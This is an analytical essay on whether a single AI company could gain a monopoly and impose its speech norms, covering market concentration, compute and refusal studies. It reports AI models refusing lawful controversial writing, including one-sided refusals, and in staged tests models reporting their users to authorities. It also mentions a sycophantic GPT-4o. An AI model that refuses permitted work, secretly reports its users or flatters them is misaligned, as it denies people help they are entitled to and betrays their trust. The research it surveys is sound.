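# How an AI monopolist could impose cultural norms, and what taxes, antitrust and regulation could do about it

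## The claim, and how a company shapes what its AI model says

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each decides what its models will help people write, look up or do. As long as several companies compete, a person who dislikes one company's rules can switch to another. Some writers on AI policy worry that only one company might be left. If people needed that company's AI to draft a letter, study for an exam or run a shop, the company's rules about acceptable speech and conduct would bind nearly everyone, though no legislature would have voted on them.

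In *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information*, Calvet-Bademunt (2024) imagined the problem arising in everyday software, with Google's Gemini model steering Gmail users towards messages that favoured some viewpoints and refusing to help with others, or Microsoft's Copilot doing the same in Word. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a January 2026 essay that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he raised this just after the danger of authoritarian governments, and pointed to the companies' data centres, their expertise and their contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom a company could "brainwash". His remark is weak evidence that the danger is real, because it is partly against his own interest and partly an advertisement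 for how powerful his product is.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the claim has five premises and a conclusion:

1. One company could come to control advanced AI.
2. People will need that AI to speak, learn and work.
3. Control would let the company make some speech or conduct costly or impossible.
4. The company would have reason to do so.
5. The company's wealth would help it keep its position.
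6. So there is a good case for public action.

The premises can fail separately. No company may ever pull far enough ahead of its rivals. Or one could, but if AI remains only a convenience, that company's rules will matter little. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expects AI to become more than a convenience. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares future AI to basic internet infrastructure, and gives this as a reason to impose few rules that could limit intellectual freedom. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this forecast, though it uses the forecast to argue for restraint on its own part.

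Premise 3 fails if users can easily get around the company's rules. Premise 4 fails if a monopolist has nothing to gain from policing what its customers say. But a company can impose a rule without meaning to. Calvet-Bademunt recalls that when users asked Gemini for pictures of Nazi soldiers, it produced racially diverse people. Some commentators complained that AI had become "woke", while others saw a botched attempt to correct for bias. If the second group is right, Google restricted how users could depict history without intending to.

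In his essay, Amodei warned of "personal fortunes well into the trillions" and the political influence that comes with them. He has since said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power is concentrating in a few companies (Fortune, 2026). If such fortunes don't protect a company from rivals and legislators, the harm from an AI monopoly might last a decade rather than be permanent.

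Someone can accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion in the sixth line, because it also assumes that governments have some tool that would do more good than harm. A state that could dictate what the only available AI may say might be a worse censor than the company.

### Monopoly, exit and norms

A firm has *market power* when it can raise prices, lower quality or impose terms without losing most of its customers. Market power comes in degrees, and a *monopolist* has the most because its customers have no adequate substitute. Here, that means the sole supplier of AI at the level people need. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and alter it. But it frees a customer from the monopolist only if it is good enough for that customer's task. The same model might be adequate for a student but not for a drug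 company.

*Exit* means leaving one supplier for another. It is the customer's main defence where rivals exist, but a customer can lose that option even while the rivals are still in business. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* points out that private American companies and the US government can cut other countries off from frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) at short notice. The essay predicts that those countries will invest more in open-source alternatives as a result, though it also says that frontier models are hard to train. A customer abroad could therefore have several competing suppliers, all under one government, and lose access to all of them at once.

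A *cultural norm* is a shared rule about what it is acceptable to say or do, which people usually uphold through approval and disapproval rather than law. Companies often argue for norms in advertisements and open letters, which their customers can ignore. *Norm enforcement* penalizes people for breaking a norm or prevents them from breaking it. For example, a software firm argues for a norm when it publishes an essay against swearing, and enforces one when its word processor refuses to type swear words.

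### Three versions of the same firm

In a 2025 online debate about Anthropic's Claude 4 models, a commenter invented a firm called OpenAnthropic, whose models refuse to help with Blorple projects much more often than with Greeble projects. The example shows how much depends on whether users can switch to another company's models. The nonsense words keep the reader's politics out of the example.

In case 1, OpenAnthropic is one seller among many. A person with a Blorple project uses another company's model or an open-weight one. The commenter thought this seemed fine.

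In Case 2, OpenAnthropic has a technical lead that no rival can close. Its models are good enough at AI research to build better successors, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. The Greeble slant then spreads to everything AI is used for and becomes permanent.

Case 3 doesn't require such a lead. Progress is fast, but not fast enough to produce one. Instead, a government decides that only OpenAnthropic is responsible enough to own AI above a certain level of power, and grants it the exclusive licence it had been asking for. The outcome is the same as in case 2 but takes a little longer.

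OpenAnthropic's slant is the same in all three cases, which differ only in the customer's chance of leaving. The commenter was mostly concerned with case 3, where the firm has lobbied for its own monopoly, and suggested that a firm asking for one should include concrete measures to avoid imprinting its preferences on the future. The commenter complained that there were detailed proposals for the licence at the time, but none for how to choose the values. The other party to the debate thought case 2 likely, but both agreed that Anthropic should not be the one deciding.

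The cases leave out an arrangement that may be more realistic than any of them, in which several firms compete on price and quality but all disfavour Blorple. Calvet-Bademunt warned of something like this, an industry both "concentrated and homogenous". Customers could switch firms, but it would do them little good because every firm applies the same rule.

### Where the slant gets in

OpenAnthropic could slant its model in several ways, which differ in how fast the company can change them and how much of the change a user can see.

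The earliest is the training data. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict what text should come next. Developers set those numbers by running the model over an enormous body of text, and they choose which sites to collect, which to drop and which to weight more heavily. If they leave out a point of view, the model will tend to reproduce it badly. Outsiders can seldom check these choices. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, a note on Anthropic's technical report for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, remarks on the "expected vague description" of the data, which opens by calling it "a proprietary mix" of public internet information and other material. But training data is poorly suited to enforcing one particular norm, because the developer has to commit to it long before release and a change of mind can mean training again from the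 start.

Later training gives the developer more precise control. After its first training, a model will continue almost any text, polite or vile. People or other AI models then judge sample answers against a standard, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. Whoever writes the standard decides much of how the model will behave. Anthropic publishes its standard, *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith write that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes what Claude does. For example, they want Claude by default to discuss the arguments about abortion without sharing any opinion of its own. A business that builds a product on Claude can change some of these political defaults, within limits that Anthropic sets.

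Training a model to follow a narrow rule on one topic may also change its behaviour in areas the company never checked. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a model that learns to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional subject, even when this does not help the person. Such a model might pick up a wider habit of protecting itself at the user's expense. Askell and Carlsmith offer this as Anthropic's present understanding, not as a settled result. OpenAI admits that training sometimes teaches a model behaviour that contradicts the company's own published rules. Companies do control their models, but imprecisely. This weakens premise 3 as a claim about deliberate control and makes accidental norms more likely.

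OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, sort instructions by rank. As the company described the system in March 2026, neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can override a small set of hard rules. Most of these are prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make a bomb. Defaults rank lower, and a user can change them by asking. For example, there is a default against abuse, but a user can generally have the model insult them for fun. In one of the worked examples, a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and asking the user to justify the venture ethically first counts as a violation. Training a model not to moralise is also a decision about manners, and an anti-smoking campaigner might have made it differently.

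The company, or a business using its model, can also add instructions before a conversation starts, usually out of the user's sight. Engineers call this text the system prompt or system message. It is easy to write and works without retraining. A few words in it can have large effects. Anthropic's own tests had shown that Claude 4, when told to "take initiative" and given evidence of wrongdoing, might report its user to the authorities. Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, describes a test the programmer Theo Browne built to try the same thing on other companies' models, and concludes that the behaviour was less peculiar to Claude than people had assumed. The scenarios were staged and the models had tools for contacting outsiders, but the results show that an instruction the user never reads could lead a writing assistant to report that user.

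OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise helps ChatGPT's users, but it does not cover every product that other developers build on the same models, and OpenAI could abandon it.

A filter is a program separate from the model. It scans the user's request before the model processes it, or the answer before the user receives it, and blocks whatever matches a list of forbidden words and subjects. A company can add to the list in an afternoon. Because the filter doesn't change the model's parameters, someone who studied only the model would find no trace of the list.

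The last method is to set usage policies and ban accounts. A usage policy is a contract that sets out what customers may do with the model, and the company can close an account if it finds a breach. Calvet-Bademunt reports on a study by The Future of Free Speech, a free-expression organisation, which compared the policies of six major chatbots with international human rights law. The study found the rules on hate speech and misinformation too vague and too broad. Google prohibited "content that promotes or encourages hatred"; the chatbot Pi prohibited content that "may spread misinformation", much of which human rights standards protect. Those were the policies of 2024, and human rights law does not bind private companies. The vagueness still matters, because a broad rule lets the company decide afterwards whom the rule covers. A ban also differs in kind from a refusal, because the user loses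 access to the whole model rather than one answer. In case 1 the banned user can open an account with another company the same day, but in cases 2 and 3 there is no other company to turn to.

### How much of this a user can see

The companies publish more of their rules than they have to. When OpenAI released an earlier version of the Model Spec, it said it meant the section on limits to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. But it also says the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions and doesn't cover the monitoring and enforcement around the model. Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic may use some narrower guidelines mainly in training, without publishing them widely, though anything in them should be explicable from the published principles. They also want Claude to be open about declining a task and not to pass off a deliberately poor answer as its best.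 This rule matters a great deal for exit, because users have no reason to look for another model if they don't know that this one is holding back.

Full disclosure would not make a model neutral. The earlier Spec, as quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, noted that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." Askell and Carlsmith concede that their own approach is not fully neutral between ethical and philosophical positions. OpenAI has its models follow instructions within fixed bounds, because training them to obey only instructions it thought good for society would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This narrows the company's role, but somebody at OpenAI still has to set the bounds. Every developer gives its models some slant, so the case against a monopolist has to rest on its customers having no other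 developer to turn to.

Anthropic has tried to build a safeguard against this into the model itself. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But they count building better products as a fair way to gain power, so the rule might not apply to a company that reached case 2 simply by having the best model, although they also ask whether elections, courts and a free press can still check whoever holds the power. They expect to revise the document as their understanding improves, and because Anthropic does the training, its later management could also revise this part.

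## What it would take for one company to hold a monopoly on advanced AI

OpenAnthropic gets its monopoly from a runaway technical lead in case 2 and from a government licence in case 3. A company could also gain one in more ordinary ways. A single supplier might be cheaper than several, or a company might own something its rivals need, or it might buy them up after a crash.

Scholars disagree about how likely this is. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a few large companies already control much of what AI depends on. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, describe fierce competition today but find economies of scale that may push the market towards concentration. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that such warnings are based on a mistaken view of how the technology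 now develops.

### When one supplier is cheaper than two

A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q. The condition is that, however one divides the quantity that customers want into Q1 and Q2,

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

Economists call costs subadditive when one firm can supply a whole market for less than two or more firms could. Suppose a firm spends $100 million to train a model, and then $1 million for every billion words the model generates. If customers want 50 billion words, one firm can supply them for $150 million. Two firms that each supplied half the words would spend $125 million each, or $250 million together, because both would have to pay for training.

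With costs like these, the condition holds at any market size, because a second firm always adds another training bill. But that bill becomes a smaller share of the total cost as the market grows. If customers want 2,000 billion words, one firm needs $2.1 billion and two need $2.2 billion, so a second firm adds less than 5% to the cost. Many customers would pay that much to have a choice of supplier.

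A monopoly also depends on whether a second firm would enter the market. Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If somebody builds a second one, the two owners undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of making one more ball, and neither recovers what they spent on their factory, so nobody builds the second one. But a factory can also run out of capacity, and then a newcomer may be able to expand the supply as cheaply as the first owner. Airlines and power plants look like natural monopolies in theory but turned out not to be.

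### The cost of training

Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that AI fits the definition of a natural monopoly. A developer spends heavily on computing before it has any customers and very little on each question after that, so the average cost of a question falls as more people use the model. *AI monopolies*, the journal Economic Policy's summary of Korinek and Vipra's study, cites estimates that Google spent $650 million training its Gemini model and that the cost of training frontier models was doubling every six months.

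Goldstein and Salib answer that these sums are small compared with the market. They use a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5, about $5 billion for answering users' questions and more than $10 billion in revenue. By those numbers, one firm could serve OpenAI's customers for $6 billion, and two firms, each training its own model, could do it for $7 billion. The market still meets the condition for a natural monopoly, because one firm can serve it for less than two. But a second firm would add only a sixth to the total cost, and the revenue would cover both firms' costs.

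The $1 billion is probably too low, though, because a developer also pays for the experiments that lead up to a training run. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts roughly half of OpenAI's computing capacity, or compute, in 2025 in research and training and half in serving users. Press reports put the company's cloud bill that year at $16 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Research and training would then cost about $8 billion, and a second firm that did the same work would raise the total from $16 billion to $24 billion. Some of this research is for future models, so the current one shouldn't be charged for all of it, but a firm that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for research every year.

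### How fast followers keep up

The better reply in Goldstein and Salib is that a rival can spend less than the leader by waiting a few months and building a model about as good as the leader's old one. They give two reasons why this is cheap. First, researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months. Second, performance rises with computing power along a power law, under which doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. A firm that settles for slightly less than the best therefore saves most of the money.

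Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a better one, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib agree, but add that now the research is done, anyone can repeat the training run for about the same amount.

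This shows that a rival can cheaply match a fixed level of quality, but the leader keeps improving. Suppose the leader's training bill doubles every six months, as in the estimate that Korinek and Vipra used, and the cost of any given quality halves every eight months. A firm that stays six months behind wants a model that cost the leader half of today's bill, and better methods reduce that to about 30% of today's bill. If the leader spends $1 billion, the follower spends $300 million. Two years later, the leader spends $16 billion and the follower nearly $5 billion. The percentage is the same, but far fewer firms could afford to follow. Both rates are rough and may not last, and a follower might find cheaper ways to copy. Still, Goldstein and Salib expect fast following to continue "indefinitely", which would require at least one follower to keep paying these rising bills.

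So far, developers have published open-weight models within months of closed models with the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when customers could first use the closed model to when the developer published the open model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 was 95. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it led all open-weight models and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

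### Whether three or six months matters

For most of what people write, a delay of this length hardly matters. A model good enough to draft a complaint to a landlord in June is still good enough in December. The followers therefore protect people better against a company that polices speech than against one that overcharges for the most advanced work.

The delay matters more when people use AI against each other. A litigant whose opponent has a newer model is at a disadvantage, even if the litigant's own model writes well. The same is true in network security, where the lag is also longer. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. A company that controlled the best model could impose its rules on those uses, and some customers would accept them rather than fall behind.

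Unreleased models make it harder to measure how far rivals are behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leader finishes a model three months before selling it, a rival that seems three months behind is actually six months behind. This doesn't directly hurt customers, because nobody can buy the hidden model. But the company can use it for its own research and so improve its chances of reaching case 2 before outsiders notice.

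Goldstein and Salib also think that some market power does good. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025 for work on innovation. Firms invent to earn high profits, which last until the next inventor takes those profits away. They have no reason to invent if competition is so strong that inventing brings no reward, or so weak that they don't need to. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may be close to the best level of competition, with about four leading firms and followers that soon undercut them.

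This is a reasonable defence of temporarily high prices, which help to pay for the next model. It doesn't apply to norms, because it is hard to see how a firm's power to set rules about abortion or swearing would help to pay for that model.

### Data from users

A product has *network effects* when it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Ten people on a social network can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the users more than quadruples the possible connections. Narechania argued that AI companies could instead benefit from the data their users provide. The developer of the first popular product trains on its users' questions, and the improved product attracts more users, while late entrants never see the same data.

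Chicago Booth Review's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* (2025) reissued an interview in which the economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued that AI had no real barriers to entry, but called OpenAI's training data the best argument against his view. Text from the open web has also become harder to collect. According to the summary in Economic Policy, an estimated 79% of major US news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawler, which gives an advantage to companies such as Google and Meta that have large collections of their own.

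Goldstein and Salib reply that developers now depend less on such data. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model hard problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems. The model makes many attempts, and when one succeeds, further training makes similar reasoning more likely. The developer most needs a good supply of problems and reliable ways to check the answers. Large amounts of user feedback may even do harm. OpenAI found in 2025 that training on users' preferences had made a version of GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

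This works well for mathematics and code. It works less well for jobs whose results can't be checked automatically, and Goldstein and Salib allow that user data might become important again for those jobs. They imagine a model learning electrical work by watching a video feed and directing a person's hands. They doubt that this person counts as a user, since the company might have to pay for the person's time. Even so, a company that already had a million electricians as customers would find it easier to arrange this kind of training.

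AI products differ in character. Some people find Claude's manner less irritating than ChatGPT's, and some pay for both. So as long as a firm has rivals, an unpopular slant in its product gives them a selling point.

### Chips and cloud computing

Narechania and Sitaraman think an analysis of monopoly in AI should look beyond the market for models. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The lower layers have few suppliers. When they wrote, Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. Only the Taiwanese company TSMC and Samsung could manufacture such chips, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines needed for the smallest ones, which cost up to $200 million each.

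An open-weight model doesn't solve this, because whoever downloads it still needs chips to run it. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a cloud company could favour its own AI products over those of the developers who rent from it, or sell its cloud services and AI products only as a bundle. Goldstein and Salib, who argue against expecting an AI monopoly, deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, where Narechania and Sitaraman's case for expecting one is strongest. Goldstein and Salib agree that both look more concentrated than the market for models.

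Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, and Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* describes the investment as largely a way for Microsoft to protect its cloud business.

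So far, however, the owners of compute have rented it to their competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic even though its Gemini competes with Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. An owner that refused such a customer would lose the income, and the customer could try other owners. Ownership of compute would produce a single AI supplier only if one company owned most of it, or if all the owners refused to rent to competitors at the same time. Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of the compute.

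The leading developers might also use so much compute that little is left for others. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and grew by about a third each year, it would reach about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this illustration naive, and it ends with two firms rather than one. But other developers would struggle to get chips long before the two firms reached 80%. Rental prices for AI chips had already risen by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI thought these two companies were the most likely cause.

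### Control of search results

A model's training data doesn't cover later events. To answer a question about this week's news, the developer's software sends queries to a search engine and passes the results to the model, a technique called *grounding*. Stucke argues in *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas* that this reliance on search engines gives Google power over its competitors in AI.

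Google has roughly 90% of general search outside China. It collects as much search and click data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing would in 17.5 years, and uses the data to improve its results. Its lead in data is largest for rare queries. In a week-long comparison of 3.7 million distinct search phrases, 93% were entered only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. A rival AI developer therefore wants Google's results, and Google has reason to supply them slowly, charge too much or refuse. OpenAI asked for a partnership to ground its models' answers in Google's search results, and Google declined. OpenAI began building its own web index, which is expensive. In 2020 Google estimated that it would cost Apple about $20 billion to reproduce Google's search infrastructure.

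An entrant also learns from its users which results are useful, but it needs useful results to attract them. Stucke tried to show this effect in October 2025 by asking three models to assess a blog post of his that mentioned the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk the month before. ChatGPT and Claude marked the killing as an error, and only Gemini got it right. But this was a single event, and Claude's training data ended in January 2025. Claude may not have searched at all, in which case the test is weak evidence of whose search engine is better.

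Since then, companies without Google's search engine have held the lead in AI, which also weakens the strongest version of the argument. But standard ability tests barely measure how well a model handles fresh news, so Google might still have an advantage there.

Grounding can also spread one company's judgement across several others. Google usually passes only the first ten results to a model. If five companies relied on Google for grounding, a website that Google ranked eleventh would be missing from the results behind all five models' answers, so customers could switch between them without coming across it.

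### AI that does its own research

In case 2, OpenAnthropic's models are good enough to build better successors. Fast following might fail here for two reasons. The first is that AI could speed up progress. If it doubled the pace, a rival three months behind would have as much ground to make up as one six months behind does today. Rivals would have to copy faster just to keep the gap from widening.

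The second is secrecy. Costs have fallen for everyone because methods spread through published papers, staff who change jobs and models that others can study. A company whose own AI made most of the discoveries could keep more of them to itself. Goldstein and Salib's figure of eight months for costs to halve comes from a period when human researchers did most of the work, so it may not hold once they no longer do.

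But the leader would still need compute for experiments, and its rivals would have research models too. A small lead becomes permanent only if each advance speeds up the leader's next one more than it helps its rivals, and nobody has shown that it does. Korinek and Vipra discuss a tipping point after which one firm takes the whole market, and treat it as a risk that policy should guard against. It seems about right to treat case 2 the same way. Current market shares are less useful for predicting this route to monopoly than for predicting the others.

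### A crash or a government licence

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash like the ones that followed the railway booms, unless regulators act first.

The conditions for a crash exist. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and found that this spending consumed most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. If investors lost patience, developers that depend on outside investment would be in trouble first, while Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have other businesses to fall back on. A crash would therefore be more likely to leave three or four large owners than one. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*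 is also pessimistic about consolidation after a bust, but suggests that open-weight research could outlast it and support later innovation. People could keep using the models they had already downloaded even if the developer went bankrupt.

A monopoly based on a licence is different because the company needs no advantage in cost or technology. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that officials in the Biden administration told him not to fund AI start-ups. According to the transcript in Chicago Booth Review, he said they expected AI to be "a game of two or three big companies" under the government's protection and control. His account calls for some caution because he was paraphrasing, he invests in start-ups, and he was explaining why technology executives had turned to Donald Trump. It also describes two or three firms, whereas case 3 has one.

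Still, a licence requirement could shut out fast followers more thoroughly than any technical lead, by making it illegal for them to operate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the US government debated banning open-weight models, a step in this direction, but decided against it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open software.

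### The market in late 2026

No company was alone at the frontier in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general ability (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini was closer to the top than it had been since February. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index Raschka used with a score of 368, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo.

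Compute is more evenly spread among the leading developers than talk of a monopoly would suggest. Epoch AI measured it in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
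| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The ranges for the first two overlap so much that either could have been ahead. All five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The company with the most compute also did not always have the best model. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in compute at the end of 2025, but its models were at or near the top in late 2026.

Prices have fallen sharply. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models work with) for o3, and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5, in August 2025. The price per token doesn't exactly match the price per task, because some models use many more tokens to do the same job. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind the leading closed model on one index, at 60% of the price.

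People also use these models for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual revenue. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for other businesses, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March.

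In August, Cloutier and colleagues wrote that competition now reached beyond the "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", but three months earlier Epoch AI had seen signs that these two companies were consolidating the market. The open-weight alternative also depends heavily on a few Chinese laboratories, and tighter US controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China could slow them down. If those laboratories dropped out, the best open-weight model would be one like Ergo, and customers who now wait three months would wait six.

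These facts are closest to case 1. Customers can leave, the lead passes between companies, and no government has granted an exclusive licence. But OpenAnthropic was one of many sellers in case 1, while the real market has two or three leading companies and perhaps half a dozen close behind. The economist Luigi Zingales told Mullainathan that AI was an oligopoly, a market with a few dominant firms. Zingales later said that DeepSeek's success had proved him wrong. He may have conceded too soon, since on September 1, 2026 the four highest-scoring models on Mozilla's chart were all closed.

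### A few firms with the same rules

Economists worry about an oligopoly mainly because its members might keep prices up. For someone with a Blorple project, the danger is that every firm applies the same rule, a concern Calvet-Bademunt raised. This could happen without a monopoly. Firms that compete hard on price could still share a rule because they use the same search results, answer to the same government or fear the same headlines.

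Even the optimists expect few firms. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which competition has cut AI companies' profits to about 1% of revenue, roughly what American grocery stores earn, and four companies do 6% of the world economy's work. A market with almost no profits might therefore still have few enough firms for them to adopt the same rule.

Whether customers can leave also depends on how hard it is to switch. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, links the expected economic gains from AI to markets that newcomers can enter and where users can switch at low cost. A shop that has built its ordering, accounts and customer letters around one company's model can't replace it quickly, so it may put up with rules it dislikes for years.

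Open-weight models are the main exception to a rule that all the leading companies share, because a user with the necessary skill can change how the models behave. How far these models lag behind the frontier is therefore a better measure of freedom from the leading companies' norms than how many leading companies there are. In December 2026, the lag was about three months for anyone willing to use a Chinese model.

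## How rules built into an AI model can enforce a norm

A refusal from an AI model doesn't by itself show that the company is enforcing a norm, because its effect depends on the user's alternatives. Someone who can get the text from a rival's app a minute later loses little, but a business that depends on the model and can't switch to another may lose a lot.

### Product choices, arguments and enforcement

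The maker of a storytelling app for six-year-olds is making a product choice when it leaves out murder. This doesn't harm anyone who wants to write a thriller, because other apps will help with thrillers. If a model writes what the user asked for and adds that some readers may find a certain word offensive, the company is only arguing for a norm, because the user can delete that sentence. The company starts enforcing a norm when users who ignore it lose time, money or access, or get worse results, and can't easily avoid these losses.

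Three questions help to tell when a rule has become enforcement, and how much power it gives the company:

1. Exit: can the user get equally good help elsewhere at little cost?
2. Visibility: can the user tell that a rule affected the answer, and which rule it was?
3. Contest: can the user have the decision reviewed, or the rule changed, by someone other than the people who wrote it?

Users' ability to leave matters most, because it lets them avoid a rule's penalties. But a hidden rule can enforce a norm even when users can leave, since nobody leaves over a rule they haven't noticed. A rule that users can contest can still enforce a norm, just as courts enforce the law while also hearing appeals, though the chance to contest it gives users some power over whoever makes the rule.

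In case 1, a person with a Blorple project can switch to a rival's model. The slant is also easier to see, because anyone can give two models the same request and compare the answers. OpenAnthropic also has some reason to listen to complaints. In case 2, customers have no equally good model to switch to or compare with, and OpenAnthropic can ignore their complaints.

In case 3, exit is illegal, but a government that grants an exclusive licence can attach conditions, such as requiring the company to publish its rules and hear appeals. Customers might therefore have more say than in case 2, unless the government likes the slant. The precedent from printing isn't encouraging. European authorities responded to the printing press by licensing printers (Peter, 2025, *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*). In England this gave a London guild a near-monopoly that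 lasted almost two centuries.

### Refusals

Suppose a religious publisher has three employees and releases twelve short books a year. It uses one AI company's model to edit manuscripts, translate them into Spanish, write its catalogue and answer customers. One of next year's books argues that divorce is a sin. The book is lawful, but the AI company's rules disfavour it.

The simplest thing the model can do is refuse to edit the book. Researchers have studied refusals more than any other channel because refusals are easy to count. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) tested whether six chatbots would write about controversial but lawful opinions. They asked the chatbots for the main arguments behind statements such as that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States, or that transgender women should not play in women's tournaments.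 They also asked for Facebook posts for and against each statement. Most of the chatbots produced no text for more than 40% of the prompts, and they were generally willing to argue one side but not the other.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama called this evidence anecdotal. If it is right, the one-sidedness is a bigger problem than the 40%. A model that won't write about divorce inconveniences everybody, but one that will write only the liberal pamphlet makes writing easier for that side alone.

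In a follow-up study, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) gave 64 prompts to each of eight models and found that refusals had become less common. According to the summary of their results in The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies*, xAI's Grok 4 earned a perfect score on the prompts, while the model from the Chinese company Alibaba systematically refused them. Most models were more willing to set out an argument in the abstract than to write a post for social media. That would be bad for the publisher, which wants a book that persuades people, not a neutral summary of the case against divorce.

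Some of the improvement may come from a change of method. The 2024 study tested the free chatbots on companies' websites, but in 2025 the researchers used the companies' interface for software developers. A company can put a filter on its website that doesn't apply to that interface.

The most detailed test so far suggests that refusals vary with the country a user asks about. It appears in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its social networks. In March 2026 the Board put seven requests to ten models from six companies. It varied each request to cover ten places and four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government in general, and ran every version five times. Technical failures reduced the number of answers from a possible 14,000 to 13,524.

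Five of the places, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, including Japan and the United States, either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% of requests about the second.

Gemini 3 Pro, for example, declined to make a flyer against the King of Thailand and mentioned the country's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarch. The model declined even though the Board had sent its requests from Australia, mostly to computers in the United States, and Thai law had no force in either country.

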